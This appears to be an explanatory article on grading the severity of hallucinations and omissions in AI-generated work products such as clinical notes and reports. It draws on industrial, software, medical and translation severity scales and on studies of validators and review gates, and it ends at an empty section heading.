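# Grading the severity of hallucinations in AI-generated work products, and matching automated checks to critical and minor errors

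## Hallucinations, severity, validators and gates defined

Language models, AI systems that write text by predicting what is likely to come next, now draft clinical notes, legal filings, business reports and computer code. Each draft is a work product, meaning a document, dataset or piece of code that someone will use or rely on. Some errors in these drafts do much more harm than others. A misspelled street name in a court filing is embarrassing, but an invented precedent can lose the case. Severity grading means sorting errors by the harm they would do if nobody corrected them, so that the most harmful get the most checking. Software testers, hospitals and translation agencies graded errors long before language models existed. Language models add errors that read as fluently as the true sentences around them, and add enough of them to push organisations towards automated checks.

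### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations, but they don't agree on what the word covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Later work extended it to unsupported statements in summaries, and then to almost any fluent but false output. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on the subject from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

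A hallucination can be defined as content that the source material or the facts do not support, presented as if they did. A draft that reads "the dose may have been 50 mg, but the recording is unclear" may be wrong, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because the reader can see that the dose is uncertain. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, also counts a wrong answer given with stated uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. Wrong answers with vague attribution, such as "many people believe", still count as hallucinations. The distinction matters in practice because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it.

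Two distinctions recur in the literature. The first is between contradicting the source and adding to it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls content in a summary "intrinsic" if it misrepresents the document and "extrinsic" if the document never contained it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, while one stating that China has begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine adds to it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" differently, to mean output inconsistent with the model's training data.

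The other distinction is between output that is unfaithful to the source and output that is factually false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is unfaithful to the source even though it is true, and the model would have had to give the wrong year to be faithful.

Which of these counts as the error depends on the job, and somebody has to decide before checking starts. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) judged computer-written basketball reports by whether they were true of the world. Their data recorded whether a team played at home but not where the game took place, so a report placing a Memphis home game in Memphis goes beyond the data. Yet the location is nearly always right, and readers want to know it. Meeting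 minutes should instead be judged against what was said, since they should not silently correct a speaker's mistakes. Liu and colleagues use the term "conflict policy" for a rule, fixed in advance, that determines which authority takes precedence when two disagree.

An omission is relevant information that the work product should contain but does not, such as a missing "no fever" in a clinical note. Not everything left out is an omission, since a 300-word summary cannot hold a thousand data points. Some classifications count omissions as hallucinations, including the eleven-category scheme in *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Counting them separately is safer, because a checker finds an invented statement by reading the draft but notices a missing one only if they also know the source.

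### Severity is a separate question

The terms so far describe the kind of error but not how much it matters. For instance, a system reading a prescription may fill in a field that the doctor left blank. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, sorts such fabrications into three tiers of severity. The top tier includes invented medications, which can directly harm a patient, and the bottom tier includes invented administrative details, which are "wrong, not dangerous".

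In the 2025 blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives the example of a summary of a doctor's consultation. If the summary wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive inappropriate care, whereas the same false statement about the patient's wife will probably not change the care. Both errors add a symptom that nobody had, so any classification by kind would group them together.

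Reiter simplified the pair from a study he had co-authored. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners corrected notes of 57 mock consultations and tagged an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. Both of the original errors came from a note written by a human doctor. The note called the patient's vomit mainly bilious, a word the patient never used, and said the wife and children had been vomiting when only one child had. The study's appendix lists the first error as critical and the second as noncritical.

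Reiter's "probably" matters because the same note mentions a takeaway meal four days earlier. A public-health officer tracing food poisoning would care who in the family fell ill, so the wife's invented vomiting would matter to that reader. Severity therefore depends on the intended reader and use as well as on the error. It is how bad the consequence would be if nobody corrected the error and that reader relied on it.

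Published scales divide severity at different points and use different names for the grades, but three grades are enough to begin with. A critical error could cause serious harm or reverse the decision that the work product supports. A major error materially misleads the intended reader but is not critical, and a minor error has no plausible effect on what the reader does. For the treating doctor, the invented vomiting is a critical error when attributed to the patient and a minor one when attributed to the wife.

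The total number of hallucinations is a poor guide to safety when some are more severe than others. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that System A produces 40 hallucinations in a thousand consultation notes, one of them critical, while System B produces 15, six of them critical. Ranking by hallucination rate would put B first, but patients would be better off with A. Reiter makes this argument in general terms, and there is some evidence that real models differ in this way. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a benchmark of 21 openly downloadable models, reports that models of equal accuracy can differ about tenfold in their rate of catastrophic errors.

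Minor errors still do harm, though. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) cites an industry panel's warning that even rare inaccuracies can make users lose trust in a system and abandon it. System A is therefore safer only while people still read its notes.

### True but misleading, and errors that readers dispute

Thomson and colleagues use the term context error for a statement that is literally true but misleads the reader because of its context. One of the basketball reports reads, "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points in that game, but he played for the other team, the Phoenix Suns, and almost any reader would conclude that he played for the Grizzlies. (The first sentence also contains an ordinary factual error, since Mike Conley led the Grizzlies with 24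 points.)

Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This seems right for grading by consequence, since a doctor acts on what she believes after reading the note. In a milder medical case from Moramarco and colleagues, a generated note recorded a patient as "not working" when the patient had taken a few days off sick. The note reads as though the patient were unemployed. That looks like a major error if it leaves the doctor with a materially wrong picture of the patient's life but does not change the treatment.

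Only 19 of the 418 errors that Thomson and Reiter catalogued in 21 basketball stories were context errors. Other kinds of text may contain more. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), annotators marked misleading content, meaning information taken out of context, in 19% of short hotel descriptions and plainly incorrect content in 7%, although many of the marks turned out to be mistaken.

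In other cases, readers disagree about whether there is an error at all. The basketball annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. The researchers tried a glossary, but it did not always help, because people who already knew what the word meant had no reason to look it up. Reiter asks whether a tourist attraction ten kilometres away is "close" and leaves the question open. Experts can disagree too. In one consultation note, the evaluating doctors marked several statements as incorrect, but the study's lead clinician judged them to be conditions that the consulting doctor had reasonably inferred.

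A contradiction inside a draft is easier to handle. If a note contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer", at least one statement must be removed, even if nobody yet knows which.

Claims that nobody can check are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues would mark them as unknown instead of assuming a hallucination. Thomson and colleagues observed that such claims in machine-written reports were nearly always false, probably because the systems had no access to the data behind them. A sensible practice combines both views by recording the claim as unknown and not accepting it as fact until somebody finds support for it.

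People can count the errors in the same passage differently. If a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, one person might count one wrong name and another might count two wrong numbers. The severity is the same under either count because the reader is left with the same false belief.

### Five things to keep apart

Discussions of AI errors often conflate five properties that can vary independently. The table applies them to the invented vomiting, and the entries in its last column are illustrative.

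| Property | Meaning | The patient's invented vomiting |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | What is wrong with the content | Adds a symptom absent from the consultation |
| Severity | How bad the consequence would be if the intended reader relied on it | Critical |
| Likelihood | How often errors like it occur | One note in 500 |
| Detectability | How easily a given validator or reader can notice it | Low for a doctor with only the note, high for someone with the recording |
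| Priority for repair | How soon to work on it, given the rest and the cost of a fix | High, despite its rarity |

The most common mistake is to confuse severity with likelihood and grade a serious error as less severe because it is rare. Severity is how serious an error is when it is present, so rarity belongs in the likelihood row.

Serious errors can be hard to detect. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that the confirmed hallucinations in answers about cardiology guidelines were mostly near misses, with shifted numerical cut-offs the largest group. A slightly wrong treatment threshold looks just like a correct one, and it could change who receives the treatment. Detectability also depends on the reader. Schmidtová and colleagues tested whether their annotators were paying attention by planting obvious errors, such as a sentence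 that gave a hotel in Dubai views across the Hudson River, and only 24% of the annotators passed the study's attention checks.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) objects that existing classifications ignore the reader, even though an error that someone notices and discounts differs from one that someone acts on. The objection is fair when the aim is to measure actual harm. For grading, it is still better to assume that the reader relies on the text and to estimate separately how likely the reader is to notice the error. Otherwise, reviewers grade a critical error too leniently because each expects someone else to catch it.

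Priority comes last because it depends on the other properties and on money. A team may reasonably spend an hour removing a frequent minor error before starting on a critical one that will take months, as long as something stops the critical error in the meantime.

### Validators and gates

A validator is an automated check that inspects a work product and reports pass, fail or a score. It may be a short program that looks up every cited case in a legal database, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model instructed to look for errors. A flag is a validator's report that something may be wrong.

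Suppose a validator for the basketball reports compares each claim with the official statistics and flags any claim that the statistics contradict or do not contain. It correctly passes "Marc Gasol scored 18 points". It also passes "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", because the number matches, but this is a miss, an error that the validator examined and did not flag. It then flags the statement that a Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis, because the statistics give no location. If the game was in Memphis, this is a false alarm, a flag on correct content. Thomson and Reiter (2021) report that every automatic entry in a 2021 competition for error-finding methods struggled with errors like the missed one, which depend on complex meaning or context.

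Two ratios summarise such results. Recall is the share of real errors that the validator flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors:

recall = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

precision = real errors flagged ÷ all flags

If a document has 20 errors and a validator raises 25 flags, 15 of them on real errors, recall is 15/20, or 75%, with five misses. Precision is 15/25, or 60%, with ten false alarms. The 75% is little reassurance if the document's one critical error is among the five misses, so recall is worth stating separately for each grade of severity.

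Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires checking the flagged instances. In the cardiology study, 284 of 606 flagged instances were true hallucinations, a precision of 47%. Another 235 were the verifier's own mistakes, and the rest were differences between sources or versions. Human annotators also raise false alarms. In the hotel texts, 32 of the 60 passages they marked contained no actual error. Measuring recall also requires finding the errors that nobody flagged, and a single careful reader will not find them all. In the basketball study, each trained annotator working alone found between 82% and 87% of the verified errors, and any two together found at least 95%.

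A validator only reports the result of a check. A gate is the point in the process where that result determines whether the work product is blocked, held for review, annotated or passed. The same validator can feed different gates. A flag on the patient's symptoms might hold the note until the doctor has listened to the recording again, while a flag on the wife's symptoms might add a comment in the margin. A gate can also apply to a whole system. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a checkpoint before deployment at which people compared AI summaries for 341 products with the customer reviews behind them and found 285 free of errors.

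An escaped error is one that is still present when the work product reaches its user. Some escaped errors are misses. Others were never examined, such as a wrong date in the statement of facts when the validator only looks up legal citations. Still others were flagged, but a reviewer dismissed the flag.

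## Severity scales in software and product quality engineering

The grades critical, major and minor come from the inspection of manufactured goods. Software teams, medical device makers and hospitals use related scales, but these do not all grade the same thing. A factory inspector uses "critical" to grade a flaw in an item, while a hospital's index of medication errors grades what happened to the patient. Anyone who uses these words for AI-written text has to choose what to grade, such as the error itself or its effect.

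### Acceptance sampling

A buyer who receives ten thousand fuses cannot test them all, because testing a fuse destroys it. In acceptance sampling, the buyer instead inspects a random sample from each lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot on the result. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defined three grades of defect for this purpose:

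- A critical defect would probably create unsafe conditions for people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job.
- A major defect is not critical but is likely to cause failure or to reduce materially the product's usability for its intended purpose.
- A minor defect is unlikely to reduce usability materially, or departs from a standard in a way that has little bearing on use.

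An item takes the grade of its worst defect, so an item with one critical defect and five minor ones counts as a "critical defective". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Definitions*, which apply to purchases by the US government, contain nearly the same three grades and extend them to services.

Each grade can have its own acceptable quality limit, or AQL. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) defines the limit as the worst tolerable average quality over a continuing series of lots. More serious classes of defect have smaller limits. QCAdvisor, a trade website, gives 0% for critical, 2.5% for major and 4% for minor defects as example limits for consumer goods.

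Each percentage is a limit on a supplier's average over many lots, and a single lot exactly at that limit will probably pass. Under both standards, the limit explicitly does not give suppliers permission to supply faulty goods, so a 4% limit is no reason to leave in a minor fault that an inspector has already found. The pressure on the supplier comes from rules for changing the inspection. Under the Department of Defense rules, two rejections within five consecutive lots bring in stricter inspection. If five lots then fail the stricter inspection, acceptance by sampling stops until the supplier has corrected the cause. Inspectors apply these rules separately to each class of defect, so good results on minor defects cannot make up for bad results on major ones.

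Critical defects are usually treated differently from less serious ones. The lowest AQL in the Department of Defense's sampling plans is 0.01%, not 0%, and only inspecting the whole lot can prove that it contains no defects. ISO therefore lets the responsible authority require that every item be inspected for designated critical defects, and reject the lot as soon as one is found. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), still has a clause for critical classes.

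The severity grade can also determine who may approve an exception. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the office that administers a contract can normally decide on its own whether to accept goods with minor faults. Before accepting goods with critical or major faults, the contracting officer must get agreement from the people responsible for the technical requirements and, where health is involved, from a health official.

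### Severity and priority in software

Standard 1044 from the engineering association IEEE (2010) lists the attributes that an organisation should record for each software defect. Severity is the worst failure that the defect could cause or did cause. Priority is the defect's rank for repair among other reported defects. Other attributes include the probability of further failures and the "mode", which is whether something is wrong, missing or extra. The modes correspond roughly to the contradictions, omissions and additions that researchers distinguish in generated text. IEEE made the standard inactive in 2020, as it does with standards not revised for ten years, but separating severity from priority is still useful.

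Severity and priority need separate entries because they can differ. A misspelled company name on a website's front page has minor severity because nothing stops working, but high priority because everyone sees it and a developer can fix it in a minute. A crash in a feature that the company will remove next week may be severe but low priority.

The standard's sample scale has five levels:

- **Blocking:** testing cannot continue until someone corrects the defect or finds a way round it.
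- **Critical:** the defect unavoidably disrupts essential operations and endangers safety and security.
- **Major:** the defect affects essential operations, but they can proceed.
- **Minor:** the defect disrupts only nonessential operations.
- **Inconsequential:** the defect has no significant effect on operations.

These levels are optional, and organisations may substitute their own. The standard's worked examples suggest that a scale is hard to apply consistently. In one, a security monitoring system loses power because its designers left out a low-battery warning. The example grades the failure as critical but the defect behind it as only major, even though the standard defines a defect's severity by the worst failure it caused or could have caused.

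Many software teams grade by lost function and by whether there is a workaround, meaning another way for the user to get the job done. A typical scale of this kind runs from most to least severe:

1. The defect affects critical data or functions, and users have no workaround.
2. The defect affects critical data or functions, but users have a workaround.
3. The defect affects something less important, and users need a workaround.
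4. The defect affects something less important, and users can carry on without a workaround.
5. The defect affects only appearance.

A broken payroll export button, for example, is a level 1 defect if nobody can pay the staff and a level 2 defect if a clerk can copy the figures by hand.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis rates possible failures, whereas the scales above rate defects that somebody has already found. A team lists the ways each part of a product or process might fail and what would follow, then usually scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity measures how bad the effect would be. On one automotive scale, 1 means no effect, 6 means the vehicle runs but its comfort features do not, and 10 means a dangerous failure without warning. Occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen.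 Detection measures how likely existing checks are to miss it, so a high detection score is bad.

Teams often multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and work down from the highest. A hypothetical analysis of hospital discharge letters shows how this can go wrong:

Wrong drug dose: severity 10 × occurrence 2 × detection 4 = 80

Misspelled street name: severity 2 × occurrence 8 × detection 6 = 96

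The misspelling ranks above the wrong dose because the scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad. The team could relabel the top severity grade as 20 without changing the order of the grades. The wrong dose would then score 160 and move to the top of the list, although the letters had not changed.

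Multiplication works when the numbers are real quantities. Suppose one letter in 2,000 contains a wrong dose, checks miss half of these errors, and each missed error costs £200,000 on average. The expected loss is 1/2,000 × 1/2 × £200,000, or £50 per letter. If one letter in 20 has a misspelled street, checks miss 80% of these errors, and each missed error costs £1, the expected loss is 4 pence per letter. Teams rarely have such figures for a new system, so they use scores instead.

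When only scores are available, it is safer to keep them in separate columns. Engineers do this in a criticality matrix, which shows each failure's severity and probability separately. They can then examine the most severe failures first, however rare, and use the occurrence and detection scores to order the work within each severity grade.

### Medical software and medication errors

IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, grades a whole software system by the harm it could contribute to. Class A software either cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or poses only an acceptable risk after accounting for safeguards outside the software. In classes B and C, the risk remains unacceptable despite those safeguards. The possible harm is a non-serious injury in class B and death or serious injury in class C, where serious injury includes life-threatening injury and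 permanent damage to the body. Higher classes require a more rigorous development process.

The class depends on outside safeguards as well as the program. Software that controls a drug pump might be class C by itself but fall into a lower class if a separate mechanical limit prevents an overdose.

Hospitals also need to grade errors after they occur. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention recognised the need for a standard scale in 1996, as NCC MERP recounts, and its index is still in use. The current version, from NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

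| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but caused no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it |
| E | The patient suffered temporary harm and needed intervention |
| F | The patient suffered temporary harm and needed a hospital stay or a longer one |
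| G | The patient suffered permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life |
| I | The patient died |

Categories E, F and G and the category for death require only that the error may have contributed to the outcome. An accompanying flowchart by NCC MERP (2001) leads to the category through a series of questions, such as whether an error occurred, whether it reached the patient and whether any harm was temporary. This is easier than choosing among nine descriptions at once, and it leaves a record of which question two people answered differently when they disagree on the category.

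The index classifies errors by outcome, so identical errors can receive very different categories. Suppose three doctors each prescribe ten times the intended dose of the same drug. A pharmacist catches the first error, so it is category B. The second patient takes the drug and comes to no harm, so that error is category C. The third patient takes the drug and dies, so that error is category I.

### What each scale grades

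The approaches differ in what people grade and in what they do with the result:

| Approach | What people grade | Criterion | What follows from the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance sampling | A defect, and the item that contains it | Danger, or loss of usability for the intended purpose | A separate AQL for each class, and possibly inspection of every item for critical defects |
| IEEE 1044 | A defect or a failure | Effect on operations, safety and security | No fixed action, because the organisation sets priority separately |
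| Workaround scale | A defect | Importance of the lost function and whether users have another way to do the job | Usually the order of repair and whether to delay a release |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | A possible failure | Severity, with separate scores for occurrence and detection | The order in which to redesign or add checks |
| IEC 62304 | A software system | Worst harm still possible after outside safeguards | The rigour of the development process |
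| NCC MERP index | An event | Whether the error reached the patient and what harm followed | Consistent tracking of errors, so that hospitals can learn from them |

### What carries over to generated text

Grading by consequence carries over well to AI-generated work products. In one of IEEE's worked examples, a colleague reviewing the requirements document for a financial system noticed amounts in thousands of dollars that should have been in millions. IEEE grades the defect as major, although it had not yet caused any program to fail. An AI-drafted credit report could contain the same mistake, and a reviewer could grade it by asking what the lender would do if nobody corrected it. If the lender would refuse a loan that it should have granted, the error is critical.

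The factory grades need little change to work for documents. Danger to people who depend on a product corresponds to serious harm from relying on a document. A defect that stops an aircraft from doing its job corresponds to an error that reverses the decision the document supports, and reduced usability corresponds to a reader who is materially misled. The Department of Defense supports this comparison by explicitly listing data and records among the things its sampling plans could apply to.

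Under IEEE 1044, the organisation that develops the software judges severity from its own perspective. Documents need a different perspective because the severity of an error depends on the reader, and the developer of a tool that drafts clinical notes may not know who will read them. People who know the intended readers should therefore set the grades.

A hallucination's severity grade also needs to reflect what the error could do, not only what it did. A gate checks the text before anyone relies on it, when there is no outcome to grade. Under the medication index, every error that a gate stopped before it reached a patient would be category B, whether it was a misspelled name or a fatal dose. The index is more useful after release, for recording what the errors that the gate missed did. For example, an invented symptom might be critical by its potential but category C by its outcome, if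 the patient received an unnecessary treatment and came to no harm. Both grades are worth recording because a long run of harmless outcomes may be luck.

In the NCC MERP index, a medication error that does not reach the patient is normally category B, but an error of omission counts as reaching the patient. By the same reasoning, when a summary leaves out an allergy, the omission reaches the doctor even though she sees no false sentence.

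IEC 62304 suggests a further step, grading the use before grading individual errors. One language model may draft both a hospital's staff newsletter and its discharge letters, and only the letters call for heavy checking. The standard allows safeguards outside the software to lower the class, but a doctor's review should do so only if there is evidence that the doctor finds the errors in question.

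#### Workarounds

The idea of a workaround mostly does not carry over to hallucinations. In another of IEEE's examples, an employee cannot log in to a timesheet system because the password field is missing. She knows something is wrong and calls the service desk, which might give her another way to submit her hours. A doctor who reads a plausible but false dose doesn't know she needs to find the dose another way.

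A workaround scale can therefore rank errors in generated text in the wrong order. A garbled medication list looks serious because the doctor cannot use it, but she will notice the problem and check the original prescription. A clean list with one wrong dose is more dangerous because it appears to work perfectly.

Software can also fail silently, for instance when a payroll program runs normally but deducts too much tax. In both programs and documents, users can work around an error only if they know about it. Workarounds are therefore possible for documents in a few cases. If a draft states that the dose was inaudible and must come from the prescription, the reader has a real workaround. Readers also have one when a tool has a known and regular weakness, such as always dropping middle names, provided that somebody has told them about it.

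#### Errors that do not repeat

A software fault is usually reproducible. The day after Sue's call, a colleague, Joe, reports the same missing password field. IEEE treats the two reports as two failures caused by one defect, so one code fix resolves both. If nobody can reproduce a reported failure, the team can close the report as "not found" under the sample values.

Closing a report for that reason would be a mistake with generated text. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a second run on the same recording may produce a correct note or one with a different error. The first note still contains its error and may already be in the patient's file. Reducing the randomness only partly helps, because a small change in the input can still change the output.

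Reviewers therefore need to grade the text that the reader received, which means saving it with the source material, the instructions to the model and the model's version. Correcting a saved note does not fix the system that produced it. To assess the system, reviewers need to know how often errors of that kind and severity appear over many runs. The probability bands in IEEE 1044 are too broad for this, since the sample value "low" covers everything below 40%. An invented symptom would be rated "low" whether it appeared in one note out of 500 or one in three.

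Some ordinary software faults are also intermittent, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes, so generated text differs from software in degree. Software teams often treat intermittent faults as awkward exceptions, but they are normal in generated text.

#### Lots and limits

Acceptance sampling was designed for repeated production with some variation, so it suits generated text better than an approach designed for repairing a single bug. Its assumptions still need checking, because ISO asks for each lot to contain items of a single type, made under uniform conditions at essentially the same time. A month of consultation notes from one clinic might qualify, but a new model or rewritten instructions would change the production process, and earlier results may no longer hold.

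Some of the standard's tables also assume that faults occur independently, but errors in a generated document are often linked. If a model misreads euros as dollars at the start of a report, thirty later amounts may be wrong for the same reason. For linked faults, ISO advises counting each item only as conforming or not, regardless of how many faults it contains. For generated text, that means counting reports with at least one critical error alongside the total number of errors, so that one misreading does not look like thirty separate failures.

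The special rule for critical defects may be easier to follow for text than for fuses, since inspecting a document does not destroy it. An organisation can run an automated check for invented drug names on every discharge letter and have people read only a sample for minor errors. The release rules should set the size of that sample. Software pipelines already make a similar distinction between faults that stop a build and faults that only produce a warning. But an automated check can still miss errors in any letter it examines, so checking every letter is not the same as meeting a limit of 0%.

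## Severity scales in the evaluation of AI-generated text

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text have built their own severity scales. Many of these also use the words "major" and "minor", but with different meanings. A major error is any real mistake on one translation scale, while on a clinical scale it is a mistake that could change a patient's care. Scales for factual answers often leave out harm and grade how much a claim matters to the question.

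### Translation errors and penalty points

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for grading translations, came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. An evaluator marks each error and gives it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. Accuracy covers additions, omissions and mistranslations, so the evaluator can record both hallucinations and omissions.

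W3C, the organisation that develops web standards, hosts the group that maintains MQM and aims to update it for generative AI. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of the text. Each level has a multiplier, and each category has a weight, which is 1 unless the evaluator changes it. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, gives default multipliers of 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for severe errors. W3C calls the top level critical. The score then takes two steps:

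penalty points = number of errors × category weight × severity multiplier, added up over all categories and severities

quality score = 100 × (1 − normed penalty total)

Norming makes texts of different lengths comparable, for instance by dividing the penalty points by the number of words. Suppose a translated patient leaflet of 1,000 words has four minor errors, two major errors and one severe error:

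penalty points = (4 × 1) + (2 × 5) + (1 × 25) = 39

quality score = 100 × (1 − 39/1,000) = 96.1

A leaflet of the same length with 39 minor errors and nothing worse would also score 96.1. If the only error were a tenfold overdose, graded severe, the leaflet would score 97.5, and the same error in a 10,000-word manual would give a score of 99.75. The score measures the amount of error per word, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether the text contains a dangerous error.

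Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, reports that translation buyers also found the raw scores from this method hard to read and compare, because each organisation set its own pass mark. MQM now also offers a separate model for very large samples and a calibrated model, in which the organisation sets a tolerance for errors to suit the content and the client.

#### A version without a critical grade

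The best-documented use of MQM on machine output has no critical grade. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to mark errors in news translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. For each language pair they compared ten versions of the same texts, some by machines and some by people. Their weights resemble the current defaults but are not identical:

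| Severity | Current MQM defaults | The adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 1, or 0.1 for punctuation |
| Major | 5 | 5, or 25 for a passage too garbled to mark error by error |
| Severe or critical | 25 | Not used |

The number 25 means something different in each column. In the current defaults, it is the multiplier for a single severe error, which may occur in an otherwise perfect sentence. In the adapted version, it is the penalty for a passage that makes no sense, which a reader would notice at once.

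Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical grade because its definition often depends on context. They expected translators to disagree about the boundary between major and critical errors when the text's purpose was unknown. That argument was reasonable for general news but is weaker for a discharge letter or a loan report, whose readers and purpose are known.

The researchers chose the major weight of 5 by testing how different weights affected the ranking of translation systems, not by measuring harm. They fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10 (MQM recommended 10 at the time). For each weight, they resampled the data to see whether the ranking stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. Later work kept it, including *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), which used language models to evaluate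 translations, although nobody had shown that a major error does five times the damage of a minor one.

Separating the grades still changed the results. In the Chinese-to-English texts, minor errors added 0.74 to 0.82 points to each version's average score, so they hardly distinguished the versions, while major errors added 2.71 to 5.08 points. One of the two human translations had the worst minor-error score of all ten versions but the second-best score overall. Crowd workers who had earlier given each passage a single overall rating, without marking errors, had rated that translation lowest of nine versions.

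The translators used "major" for actual errors of translation or grammar and "minor" for smaller imperfections. On this scale, the two invented symptoms in the consultation note, the patient's vomiting and his wife's, would both be major because they get the meaning wrong. The adapted scale measures how far the text departs from a correct translation, even though W3C defines severity by the effect on usability.

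### Clinical notes and the patient's care

Clinical researchers more often grade an error by how it might affect the patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. GPT-4 wrote most of the notes under varying instructions, but clinicians wrote them in one experiment.

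Fifty doctors took part, and two of them reviewed each note. They checked every sentence of the note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant information that the note had left out. They marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

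| Kind of error | Sentences affected | Major | Share that were major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omission | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true when comparing individual errors. But omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 3.4 to 1. There were roughly two major omissions for every three notes and one major hallucination for every five. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would miss about three-quarters of the major errors.

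The study's hallucination rate of 1.47% is a share of note sentences, while its omission rate of 3.45% is a share of transcript sentences. The two rates are not directly comparable, because there were nearly four times as many transcript sentences as note sentences. Patients also take several sentences to describe one symptom, so the 286 omitted sentences may amount to fewer than 286 missing facts.

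Grading both kinds of error on one scale helps in choosing between systems. The two best sets of instructions for GPT-4 produced these major errors over 25 notes each:

| Instructions | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Experiment 11 | 2 | 0 |

A team that counted only hallucinations would choose experiment 8, but experiment 11 looks much better when omissions are included. The difference between one hallucination and two in 25 notes could easily be due to chance.

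The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that better instructions brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. The human figures, about one error and four omissions per note, come from Moramarco and colleagues and include errors of every severity, so comparing them with major errors alone favors the generated notes. The two best experiments had about 3.4 and 2.2 omissions of any severity per note, which is still below four but much closer to it than the count of major omissions alone. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, which allows a fairer comparison because both sets of notes were graded the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the generated ones but fewer omissions.

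The rates are for GPT-4, an old model released in 2023. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells tools of this kind, when they wrote the paper, and they took their starting instructions from its product. They therefore had an interest in a good result, although they published their instructions and used publicly available consultations.

#### A second stage for harm

"Could change the diagnosis or management" covers everything from an unnecessary blood test to a fatal prescription. Asgari and colleagues therefore put the major errors through a second assessment, based on methods for medical devices. It grades the possible harm and the number of patients who might suffer it:

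| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

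The assessors then combined this grade with a likelihood, from very low to very high, to estimate the risk. The likelihood bands are hard to use on small tests. "Very low" means an error appears in fewer than 1% of notes, but in a test of 25 notes, an error that appears in one note already has a rate of 4%.

The word "major" also means different things at the two stages. An invented follow-up appointment could be major at the first stage, because it changes the patient's management, and minor at the second, because the worst result is a wasted journey. A published count of "major" errors from such a study is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it comes from.

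Some first-stage major errors would be critical in the three-grade scheme of critical, major and minor errors, and others would be only major. First-stage minor errors are mixed too, since they would include the note that wrongly implied a patient was unemployed.

#### Other tests of clinical severity

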